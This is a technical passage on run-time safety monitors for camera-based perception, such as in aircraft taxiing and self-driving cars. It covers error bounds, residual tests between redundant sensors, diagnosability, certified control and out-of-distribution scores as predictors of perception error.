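When the possible states need different decisions, better computation can't settle the matter. Wan and colleagues, in a draft from September 2026, prove how badly a monitor must then do. Take one decision, such as letting the camera go on steering, and two states. In state $x$ the decision is safe, and in state $x'$ it is not. Define three quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the probability that the monitor allows the decision in $x'$, a missed hazard.
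- $\beta$ is the probability that it refuses the decision in $x$, a needless refusal.
- $\delta$ is the total variation distance between everything the monitor can observe in $x$ and in $x'$. It is the largest difference that the change of state can make to the probability of any observable event, so it is 0 if the two states look identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

Then

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

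The monitor allows the decision in $x$ with probability $1-\beta$ and in $x'$ with probability $\alpha$. Its answer depends only on what it observes, so these probabilities can differ by at most $\delta$, which gives $1-\beta \le \alpha + \delta$. This proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to set-based checks, learned failure detectors and any future method.

Suppose the aircraft is taxiing in rain and the camera-based estimate is "centred and straight". In the harmless case, the aircraft is 1 m from the centreline and parallel to it. In the dangerous case, it is 4 m away, points 7 degrees towards the edge and, under the earlier braking assumptions, has less than a second left to start braking. If the estimates are the same in both cases, a monitor that uses only the estimates has $\delta = 0$. To miss the dangerous case at most 1% of the time, it has to stop the aircraft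 at least 99% of the time in the harmless case. With $\delta = 0.3$, a monitor that misses the dangerous case 5% of the time still has to stop the aircraft at least 65% of the time in the harmless case.

The raw image contains more information than the estimate, so a monitor that uses the image may have a larger $\delta$. But the monitor has to distinguish wet-runway images that lead to a small estimation error from those that lead to a large one. Distinguishing rain from sunshine is much easier, but a monitor that can do only that will stop the aircraft every time it rains.

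More readings help the monitor tell the two states apart, but only slowly. If the sensor noise is Gaussian and independent from one reading to the next, the bound that Wan and colleagues derive on $\delta$ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If the mean reading differs between the two states by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the monitor needs at least 324 readings before $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can both be as low as 5%, which takes 32 s at ten readings a second. If the two states give exactly the same readings, waiting doesn't help.

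The case $\delta = 0$ has a long history in control theory, and Wan and colleagues claim no priority for it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which concerns monitors for AI agents, states it as a design rule: if two histories look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can be exact. (Wan and colleagues also show that repeated requests to a monitor can raise the chance of a miss, which affects the design of the switch.)

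Safe operation is still possible under the bound, and Wan and colleagues list three ways to achieve it. A designer can prevent the dangerous state from arising. For example, limits on speed and turning might guarantee that an aircraft known to be near the centreline cannot be 4 m away a second later. Alternatively, the machine can use only commands that are safe in every state it can't rule out, as GUARDIAN does. If no such command exists, it has to hand over to the fallback. Braking in a straight line works in both of the taxiing cases above if it starts at once, so the bound causes this aircraft to make some unnecessary stops. A drone that can't stay airborne without its camera has no equally simple command, and needless refusals are a much more serious problem for it.

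## Comparing redundant sensors and checking consistency

A harmless state and a dangerous one can produce the same camera estimates, and a second source of information may tell them apart. If the camera places a taxiing aircraft on the centreline and a GPS receiver places it 5 m to the right, at least one is wrong by 2.5 m or more, and the monitor can detect this without knowing the true position.

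### The residual test

The difference between two estimates of the same quantity is a residual. Let $y$ be the aircraft's true cross-track error, meaning its distance from the centreline. The camera gives $\hat y_c = y + e_c$ and GPS gives $\hat y_g = y + e_g$. The standard test has four steps:

1. Subtract the estimates. The true position cancels, which leaves $r = \hat y_c - \hat y_g = e_c - e_g$.
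2. Work out the variance of $r$ when both sources are healthy. If their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_g$ and correlation $\rho$, it is $S = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\rho\sigma_c\sigma_g$.
3. Compute the normalised squared residual, $q = r^2/S$.
4. Raise an alarm if $q$ exceeds a threshold. If healthy errors are Gaussian with zero mean, $q$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of checks and 10.83 in 0.1%.

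If the sources estimate several quantities, $r$ is a vector, $S$ is its covariance matrix and $q = r^\top S^{-1} r$. The number of degrees of freedom equals the number of quantities, so the 0.1% threshold for position and heading together is 13.82.

Suppose the normal errors of the camera and GPS are independent, with standard deviations of 0.4 m and 1.0 m. Then $S = 1.16$ m². If the camera reads 0.3 m and GPS reads 4.6 m, the residual is −4.3 m and $q$ is 15.9, which is above 10.83, so the alarm sounds. The alarm sounds whenever the readings differ by more than 3.5 m.

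This test reliably catches large errors. A camera error of 7 m, enough to put the aircraft on the grass, raises an alarm in 99.9% of checks. But an error of 1.5 m, which breaks the 1.3 m limit, raises one in only 3%. A GPS receiver with a standard deviation of 0.2 m would lower the alarm threshold to about 1.5 m, but an aircraft with such a receiver could steer by GPS instead of the camera.

False alarms are also more frequent than 0.1% suggests. At ten checks a second, it means one every 100 seconds if the checks are independent. Reducing that to one an hour raises the alarm point to 4.5 m. (Accumulating residuals over time can reveal smaller errors, at the cost of delay.)

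### Why identifying the faulty source takes three

A 4 m residual can come from a 4 m camera error in one direction or a 4 m GPS error in the other. This may not matter for the taxiing aircraft, because it can brake in either case. But a machine that is meant to keep operating on its healthy sensors must identify them. With three sources, if only one has failed, it is the one that disagrees with the other two.

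The general theory comes from work in 1967 by Preparata, Metze and Chien on computers whose processors test one another. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied it to perception modules. Tests by a healthy module are correct, while tests by a faulty module can give any result. A system is $t$-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, as long as there are at most $t$ of them. With $n$ modules, this is true if and only if:

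- $n \ge 2t+1$;
- at least $t$ other modules test each module;
- for every whole number $p$ from 0 to $t-1$, any group of $n-2t+p$ modules tests more than $p$ modules outside the group.

So identifying one faulty module takes at least three modules, and identifying two takes at least five. If two out of four modules were faulty, they could pass each other and fail the healthy pair, while the healthy pair would pass each other and fail the faulty pair. The results would look the same if the other pair were faulty.

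A system can have enough modules but too few tests. Suppose five modules are arranged in a ring and each tests only the next. If module 1 fails module 5's test and all the other tests pass, module 1 is faulty, but module 2 might be too, because only module 1 tests it. The ring is therefore only 1-diagnosable. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone analyse a more realistic example, a car's localisation system with 11 modules that use GPS, lidar (laser ranging), cameras, inertial sensors and a map. It is also only 1-diagnosable.

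Checks between successive readings can raise the number of faults that can be identified. The three fastest modules in that system publish 100 times a second and are 1-diagnosable on their own. Linking three successive readings from each makes the combined graph 3-diagnosable. But faults are counted separately for each reading, so one module that stays faulty for all three readings counts as three faults.

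### Driving experiments

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) applies the approach to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by lidar, camera and radar, and a fusion module merges the results. For each pair of these four outputs, three tests compare the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 m) and their classes, which makes 18 tests in total.

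The number of faults the tests can identify depends heavily on what we assume about them. If a test fails exactly when something it covers is faulty, the system is 5-diagnosable. If a test may also pass when everything it covers is faulty, for example because both detectors miss the same pedestrian, the number drops to 3. If a test may pass whenever there is any fault, it drops to 0. Antonante and his colleagues say such tests are the easiest to implement, and their own non-probabilistic algorithm assumes them, so the theory provides no guarantee for it.

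They also trained a probabilistic model that learns how reliable each test is and finds the most likely set of faults. Across ten scenarios, including a hidden pedestrian and an overturned truck, it identified faults with 93.3% accuracy. A simple rule that always attributes the fault to the less reliable sensor, using a ranking fixed in advance, reached 92.4%. Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was 89.1% accurate at detecting that something was wrong, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic model, which sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor that only has to trigger a fallback seems to gain little from the more elaborate diagnosis.

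In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera didn't, so a test failed 7.2 s before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 s to stop. In ten runs in varied light and weather, the warning came 7.5 s ahead on average, without false alarms. But in the run the paper describes in detail, the alarm stopped for a few metres during the approach. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the lidar and camera both missed it, so their outputs agreed. A monitor that cancelled its alarm as soon as the tests passed would have let the car drive on towards the deer.

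### Diagnosis without a second sensor

A model of how each fault would affect the data can partly replace a redundant sensor. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, start with a list of possible faults. For each one, they predict how a set of simple image measurements, such as sharpness and the number of detected feature points, would be distributed if that fault were present in the current situation. They call these predictions counterfactual because the model imposes each fault in turn, whether or not it has occurred. When the real measurements $r$ arrive after command $u$, Bayes' rule updates the weight of each fault:

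$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, p(r \mid u, \text{fault } i)}{\sum_j w_j\, p(r \mid u, \text{fault } j)}.$$

The machine can also choose commands that make the diagnosis easier. It searches for commands that make the predicted distributions differ most from each other and from the healthy case, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

Han and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with one camera near an asteroid and tested three kinds of fault: a rapidly rotating view, a broken lens and a poorly lit surface. Every method, including fixed thresholds, identified the severe faults within 0.4 s, but only the method that chose its own commands succeeded in all three cases when the faults were mild.

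The method assumes that there is only one fault and that it is on the list. It also predicts the measurements from the estimated state, which a camera fault may already have corrupted.

A taxiing aircraft could use a simple form of this by turning slightly. If the camera's heading estimate doesn't change, it is probably stuck at "straight". However, the turn wouldn't reveal a constant position offset, and it would move the aircraft closer to the runway edge.

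### Objects that vanish or jump

Perception outputs can also contradict physics or their own recent past. A GPS position may fall in a lake on the map, or a series of acceleration readings may exceed what the brakes can produce. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, allows engineers to write such rules precisely. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone take an example from work on Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), a version designed for perception. If an object is a cyclist with probability above 0.7, the same object should still be a cyclist with probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames:

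$$p_t(\text{cyclist}) > 0.7 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{t+k}(\text{cyclist}) > 0.6 \quad \text{for } k = 1,\dots,5, \text{ at every } t.$$

The rule refers only to outputs, so a monitor can check it on board. Balakrishnan and colleagues built PerceMon (2021) to monitor such perception rules while the system runs. The monitor can raise an alarm as soon as one frame breaks the rule. But the rule relies on a tracker to identify "the same object", and if the tracker swaps two road users, the rule may be violated even though both classifications are correct. The rule is also always satisfied if the detector never detects the cyclist.

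Antonante and his colleagues added checks that compare frames over time to their driving tests, such as whether an obstacle had jumped between frames. The share of reported output faults that were real rose from about 90% to 97% for the best model, but overall accuracy hardly changed.

Temporal logic can also express the error limit itself, but only for testing. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta write a contract with a 2 m bound on the error in another car's position along the road, and check it on simulation records, where the true position is available. The check shows whether perception or control was at fault in a crash, and also finds component failures that did not cause one.

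### The Collins taxiing system

Collins Aerospace built a complete run-time assurance system for the taxiing problem, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes it. A neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's cross-track error independently of the network:

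- The GPS monitor adds up GPS velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and its estimate also resets the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements. It starts from the best GPS or vision estimate and takes over if both of those are unavailable.

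A selector continually picks the most confident of the three monitors instead of having them vote. A contingency manager then issues a normal, slow or halt command based on the aircraft's estimated position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to become more certain. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, which helps the aircraft recover from a temporary slow or halt command.

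The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. The proofs cover the logic of these two components but can't show that a position estimate is accurate.

For the demonstration, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then taxied at 16:00, and another learned only from afternoon images and taxied at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, and in the noon run the predicted cross-track error triggered the slow and halt commands. Cofer's slides illustrate this with pictures but give no counts of runs, missed detections or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the parts work together but not how reliable they are.

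The system checks where the aircraft is or where it will stop, not whether the network has broken an error limit. This avoids stopping for harmless errors, but it leaves less time to react, because the command changes only when the aircraft is already heading into danger.

The three monitors are also not fully independent, because the vision monitor resets the GPS position and either of them can provide the starting point for the inertial estimate. If glare creates a false centreline 3 m to the left, a reset could copy that error into the GPS estimate, and from there into the inertial one. But without resets, the estimates drift. A velocity error of 0.05 m/s adds up to 3 m in a minute, and an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² adds up to 18 m.

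### Certified control

In a set of slides, Cofer asks whether monitors can be simpler to verify than the network they guard. Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be simpler. The monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and keep the car safe in a wide range of conditions. The last two requirements take sophisticated perception, which makes the monitor too complex to verify.

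One approach, developed at MIT with partners, requires the main system to submit a certificate with each action it proposes. The certificate contains sensor data, signed by the sensor so that nobody can alter it, and an interpretation of that data. A small monitor checks whether this evidence supports the action and blocks the action if it doesn't. The check can be simple even if the main system may need a neural network to find good evidence.

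To drive straight ahead, for example, the main system submits lidar points from beyond the stopping distance as its certificate. Each point shows that the laser beam met nothing on the way. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane without large gaps. In tests with a model car, the main system filtered out confetti that stood in for snow, and the monitor accepted the remaining points. When the researchers made the filter remove thin obstacles too, the missing points left a gap and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor took 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the main system. The size of the permitted gap determines which obstacles the monitor can rule out. With one setting, it could rule out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph, so it would catch a car but could miss a motorcycle.

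A certificate for lane lines contains the camera image and the proposed lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and on visible paint. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong detections, but it also rejected certificates when the paint was faded or other cars hid the lines. Each check took 0.18 s on a laptop, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for production.

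A bright reflection on a barrier can look like a lane line. A third certificate therefore adds lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test, the monitor rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But the monitor has to rely on the main system's calculation of where the ground is.

For the taxiing aircraft, such a certificate would stop the network from reporting a centreline where there is no paint. It wouldn't necessarily catch an error in the aircraft's position, because the main system also supplies the conversion from image to ground coordinates. If this conversion is shifted sideways by 2 m, the lines are still parallel, correctly spaced and on the paint.

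### When the sources fail together

Redundancy is most useful when sources fail independently. If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given obstacle is 1 in 10,000. With three such detectors, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 2% of obstacles appear in fog, where each detector misses 40% of them, and that each misses few enough in clear weather to keep its overall miss rate at 1%. Even if the detectors' misses are independent within each kind of weather, two detectors both miss about one obstacle in 310, and three all miss about one in 780. Adding the third detector makes joint misses only 2.5 times rarer, compared with 100 times rarer if the misses were independent overall.

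A shared error weakens the residual test directly, because it cancels in the subtraction. Take the earlier example, with a 7 m camera error and an alarm when the readings differ by more than 3.5 m. Replace GPS with a source that has the same random noise but also picks up part of the camera's error:

| Share of the 7 m error in the second source | Chance of an alarm per check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
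| 30% | 90% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.4% |

Voting among three sources can make detection worse. If the radar had still detected the deer while the camera and lidar missed it, a majority vote would have rejected the radar's correct detection.

The common cause may be inside the software. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone point out that two classifiers trained on similar data can give the same wrong label, and that comparing them will not reveal the error. A shared map has a similar effect. If a runway database puts the centreline 2 m from the painted line, every estimate that uses the database is off by the same 2 m.

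Sources that work on different physical principles are a better choice. For example, fog can blur a camera image but doesn't affect GPS, and tall buildings can make GPS unreliable without blurring the image. Even then, designers need evidence from joint tests that the sources fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that two detectors miss together less than once in 10,000 obstacles, a designer needs to test them on about 30,000 independent obstacles with no joint misses. The sample has to include as much fog as the machine will meet in service.

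## Using out-of-distribution scores to predict perception error

An aircraft with only one camera has no second position estimate to check against, but it can compare each new image with the images its network was trained on. An out-of-distribution score measures how different an input looks from the training data. Computing it requires neither the true state nor another sensor, but the score is a good alarm only if unfamiliar images coincide with large errors on that particular system.

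*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early robot with such an alarm, a small car. One network estimated from camera images whether a manoeuvre would end in a collision. When a second network flagged an image as unfamiliar, the car switched to a more cautious rule that didn't use the first network. Sinha and colleagues use the same type of score for the taxiing aircraft, but they point out that Richter and Roy treated the collision network as faultless on familiar images. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a road vehicle with a monitor that looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When the monitor finds one, the vehicle switches to simpler software that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians.

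### Computing the scores

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image $z$ into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it learns only from clear mornings, it usually rebuilds other conditions less well. With $E$ for the compression and $D$ for the rebuilding, the score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(z) = \|z - D(E(z))\|^2.$$

Sinha and colleagues use this score. It adds up the errors of all pixels, so an unusual sky can raise it as much as a smeared centreline.

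Other scores use the perception network itself. Its last layer before the output turns each image into a list of features $\phi(z)$, perhaps 512 numbers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the average training features $\mu$, relative to their normal spread, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes:

$$s(z) = (\phi(z)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(z)-\mu).$$

(A classifier has one average per class, and the score is the smallest of the distances.) The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the $k$-th closest training image $z_{(k)}$ in feature space:

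$$s(z) = \|\phi(z) - \phi(z_{(k)})\|.$$

It works better than a single average when the training features form separate groups, such as day and night, but the monitor has to store all the features.

Classifiers offer two cheaper scores. A classifier computes a number $f_k$ for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ with the softmax function. The softmax and energy scores are

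$$s_{\text{softmax}} = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

An image with logits of 5 and 1 has a top probability of 98.2%, and so does an image with logits of 1 and −3, because only the difference between the logits affects the probability. Their energy scores are −5.0 and −1.0, and the higher score marks the second image as less familiar. The taxiing network has no classes, so neither the top probability nor the energy score can be computed for it.

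An ensemble is a set of $m$ networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. If their estimates are $\hat x_1, \dots, \hat x_m$ with average $\bar x$, their disagreement is

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|\hat x_i - \bar x\|^2.$$

The computing requirements below assume 512 features and 40,000 training images, the same number the taxiing network had. For comparison, ResNet-18, a small standard image network, needs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image.

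| Score | Preparation | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Train an autoencoder on unlabelled images | One pass through the autoencoder |
| Mahalanobis distance | Compute the mean and covariance of the training features | About 0.3 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | Store the training features (about 80 MB) | About 20 million multiplications |
| Softmax or energy | None | One exponential per class |
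| Disagreement among five networks | Train four more networks on labelled images | Four more passes, about 7 billion multiplications |

### Unfamiliar images and large errors

An alarm that sounds on unfamiliar images can be right or wrong in two ways each:

| | Error inside the limit | Error outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | Correct silence | Missed violation |
| Unfamiliar image | False alarm | Correct alarm |

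Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give examples of both mistakes from a network that sorts small photos into ten classes. Brightening the test photos cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 38%, but the network still recognised a washed-out cat. It also misclassified an unaltered photo of a frog from the same collection as the training photos.

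A dusting of snow on a runway might change most of the pixels in an image but leave the centreline easy to see. A clear-morning image with a long tar-filled crack beside the centreline might resemble the training images, but the network might follow the crack instead of the centreline.

### How well the scores predict error

In the taxiing simulations, the unfamiliar images were nearly the same ones that produced large errors. Sinha and colleagues set their alarm to miss at most 5% of violations, and it gave hardly any false alarms in 900 test runs. However, heavy weather both changed the images and degraded the estimates, which is probably the easiest setting for such a score.

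The results for runway detection are much less encouraging. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a network trained to draw a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a false box. A correct box had to overlap the true one by at least 70%. One monitor rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training set. Another rejected detections whose values in the network's last layer were unlike those of correct detections from training.

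They tested both monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and then on corrupted copies of the same images. Their published figures give these shares:

| Test images | Network wrong | Image monitor rejects: wrong / right | Feature monitor rejects: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Fog, heavy | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
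| Random noise, heavy | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

On uncorrupted images, the image monitor was hardly better than rejecting 19% of images at random. In heavy fog it caught nearly every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image, and the network was right on 71% of them. The monitor detects fog well but is almost useless for predicting which foggy images the network gets wrong.

The feature monitor did better on uncorrupted images. In heavy noise it was worse than chance, probably because it checks only the boxes the network draws. If noise hides the runway and the network draws no box, the monitor has nothing to reject.

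A third monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors on uncorrupted images and rejected 39% of the correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system isn't available often enough for safety-critical use. Their image monitor was deliberately simple, so a better one might perform better.

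Disagreement has a different weakness. It can't exceed the range of the predictions, so it stays small when all of them are wrong in the same way. *UfM* (2026) tested disagreement on networks that estimate depth from a single image, by comparing predictions from several viewpoints. On outdoor scenes extremely unlike the training data, the predictions might differ by only a metre while the errors were tens or hundreds of metres. An ensemble on the taxiing aircraft would have this problem if rain made all its networks report "centred".

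Some recent scores are more directly related to the perception error. Chan (2026), in *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, studied a network that locates known points on an object, from which other software calculates the object's orientation. Chan defined a failure as a rotation error above a chosen limit. Measurements of how well the points fit the object's known shape predicted failures better than the network's confidence in each point. The method uses a classifier trained on labelled failures to combine these measurements. In scientific simulation, *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) fits an exponential curve that converts a likelihood score into an estimated error. The fit needs only about 64 labelled samples, but applying it to new conditions requires samples from those conditions.

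### Unfamiliar inputs as the wrong target

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should aim to reject wrong outputs, and that an input's unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong, whether or not it looks unfamiliar. With this definition, developers don't have to decide how bright a photo must be before it counts as unfamiliar. They can also easily test a monitor against it by running the network on their labelled data.

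One study simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which rejects every one of them and nothing else. The study tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with each of two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed more when the images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct results.

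The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses depends on how many of the test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If half the images are unfamiliar, a detector that flags all of the unfamiliar images and none of the familiar ones misses 8% of the network's errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, which may be closer to everyday service, the same detector misses 89%.

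The choice of target can also change which score looks best. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared the softmax score with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients, at thresholds that accept 95% of normal images. When all validation images counted as normal, the rate of wrongly accepting unfamiliar images was 27.5 percentage points higher for softmax than for GradNorm. When only correctly classified images counted as normal, the rate of wrong acceptance was 16.6 points lower for softmax.

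Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also object to these scores because they often fail to detect unfamiliar images. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random training-class image only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax, energy and similar scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 larger networks.

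However, some of what they count as failure is useful for predicting error. They show that softmax-type scores flag familiar photos that contain several objects, because more than one label could be right. This is a mistake when the goal is to find unfamiliar photos, but a monitor that looks for wrong outputs should flag them. They also warn against the popular remedy of training the network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. In their test, this improved detection but cut accuracy by over 10% on images with changed conditions.

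The best reply to Guérin and colleagues is that a designer can measure errors only in conditions that someone has sampled. The runway study, which Guérin also co-authored, recommends using both approaches, first checking the input to remove images unlike anything in training, then checking the network's features to detect errors among the rest. The feature monitor failed in heavy noise, which supports this order. Rejecting unfamiliar images is also reasonable when the safety case has no evidence about them, even if the network would have handled many of them well.

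Another response is to redefine unfamiliarity. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that Averly and Chao define it by whether the particular model predicts correctly. For landing aircraft, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the internal features that the network normally relies on are present. An image might look normal and produce a confident estimate even though the features that respond to runway markings are inactive. This check is more specific than measuring distance from the average, but it depends on having identified the right features.

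### Why no score works everywhere

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. The paper defines the task as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the training set grows. The algorithm must do so at one guaranteed rate for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data in a stated family.

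Suppose, for example, that a monitor measures only brightness, and normal images lie between 0.4 and 0.9. At one airport, all unfamiliar images are darker than 0.4. At another, the unfamiliar images lie between 0.7 and 0.9 and far outnumber the normal images in that range. The best detector accepts a brightness of 0.8 at the first airport and rejects it at the second. But both airports supply the same training data, so any algorithm produces the same detector for both and does badly at one of them.

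Detecting unfamiliar images can be impossible even when they never overlap with normal ones. A detector that can apply only one brightness threshold can reject dark images or bright ones, but not both, and the training data don't show which it will need to reject. A second threshold would let it reject both, but two thresholds would still fail if the normal images formed two groups, day and night, and the unfamiliar ones were taken at dusk, with brightness in between.

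Out-of-distribution detection is learnable under stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that, for fully connected networks and normal and unfamiliar data that don't overlap, the task is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that the result is probably of little practical use. If the number of possible normal distributions is finite, the task is learnable if and only if each distribution has a single detector that is close to the best against every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. This is most plausible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the normal ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors.

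*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. OOD detection then becomes learnable in several cases where it was impossible under the stricter definition. This is of limited help to an engineer, who can't tell in advance how many images are enough without knowing the distribution.

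The theorems of Fang and colleagues concern images of new classes, the usual meaning of "out-of-distribution" in the field, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. They don't strictly cover a wet runway, which is in the same class as a dry one. But the same difficulty applies to predicting perception error. Clear-morning images are consistent both with a network that works in rain and with one that doesn't, so only data from rain can show whether the aircraft's network works there.

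### Testing a score on one's own system

Since neither theory nor benchmarks can identify the right score for a particular machine, its designers have to test the candidates:

1. Record runs with a reference instrument that gives the true state. Include ordinary service conditions as well as conditions that break the error limit, and degrade some images on purpose.
2. Set aside whole runs or whole sites for the test. Dario and colleagues separated their training and validation images by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar.
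3. Prepare each score from the training data. For feature-based scores, leave out the images on which the network's error exceeds the limit. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified images, one monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.
4. For every test image, record the score $s$ and the perception error $e$, and mark whether $e$ exceeds the limit.
5. For each possible threshold $c$, calculate the two rates

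$$\text{miss}(c) = \Pr(s \le c \mid e \text{ outside the limit}), \qquad \text{false}(c) = \Pr(s > c \mid e \text{ inside the limit}).$$

6. Plot one rate against the other for each score, first for all images together and then for each weather condition separately.

If a score is unrelated to the error, its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 1 at every threshold, so the sum for a useful score has to be well below 1. On uncorrupted images, the image monitor in the runway study had a miss rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 19%, which add up to 0.99.

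Usually only the part of the plot with very low false-alarm rates matters, because the monitor checks every image. Suppose one score catches 60% of violations at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 80% at 10%, while another catches 20% and 99% at the same two rates. The second may well have the better average over all thresholds, but the first is better for an aircraft that can't stop for a false alarm every few seconds.

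Correlation can mislead in a similar way. In one comparison in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), one uncertainty measure had a correlation of 0.50 with a classifier's errors and another had 0.35, but the second was better at ranking wrong predictions above correct ones. It also helps to sort the images by score and plot the average error of the most trusted 10%, 20% and so on, as *Uncertainty-Aware Mapping from 3D Keypoints to Anatomical Landmarks for Markerless Biomechanics* (2026) does for body tracking. If the most trusted images have errors as large as the rest, the score is useless as an alarm.

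The plots for separate conditions show whether the score predicts error or only detects the weather. If all the violations happen in rain and all the good estimates in sunshine, a score that only detects rain gets a perfect result. The test therefore needs rainy images with small errors and sunny images with large errors. If the designer changes the error limit, the set of violations can change, so the rates need recalculating.

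The number of independent violations limits what the test can show. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a designer needs about 60 independent violations with none missed. All the bad images from a single rainy run count as little more than one. The 60 also have to come from runs that weren't used to set the threshold, because a threshold chosen to catch every violation in one set of runs will miss none in that set.

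## Training a model to predict perception failures

An out-of-distribution score doesn't use examples of failure, so it can't show which unfamiliar images lead to large errors. A designer who has recordings of failures can train a second model to predict them. In this approach, called introspective perception, the second model usually receives the same images as the perception module and predicts how wrong the module's output will be.

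Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, give a general definition. They write the module's estimate $\hat x_t$ as the true state $x_t$ combined with an error $\delta x_t$:

$$\hat x_t = x_t \oplus \delta x_t, \qquad \delta x_t \sim \phi(z_t, y_{t-1}).$$

For plain numbers, $\oplus$ is addition. The raw sensor data are $z_t$, and $y_{t-1}$ is any earlier estimates the module uses. The second model learns $\phi$, the distribution of the error for a given input. A monitor for the taxiing aircraft needs only one number from this distribution, the probability that the error exceeds 1.3 m or 7 degrees.

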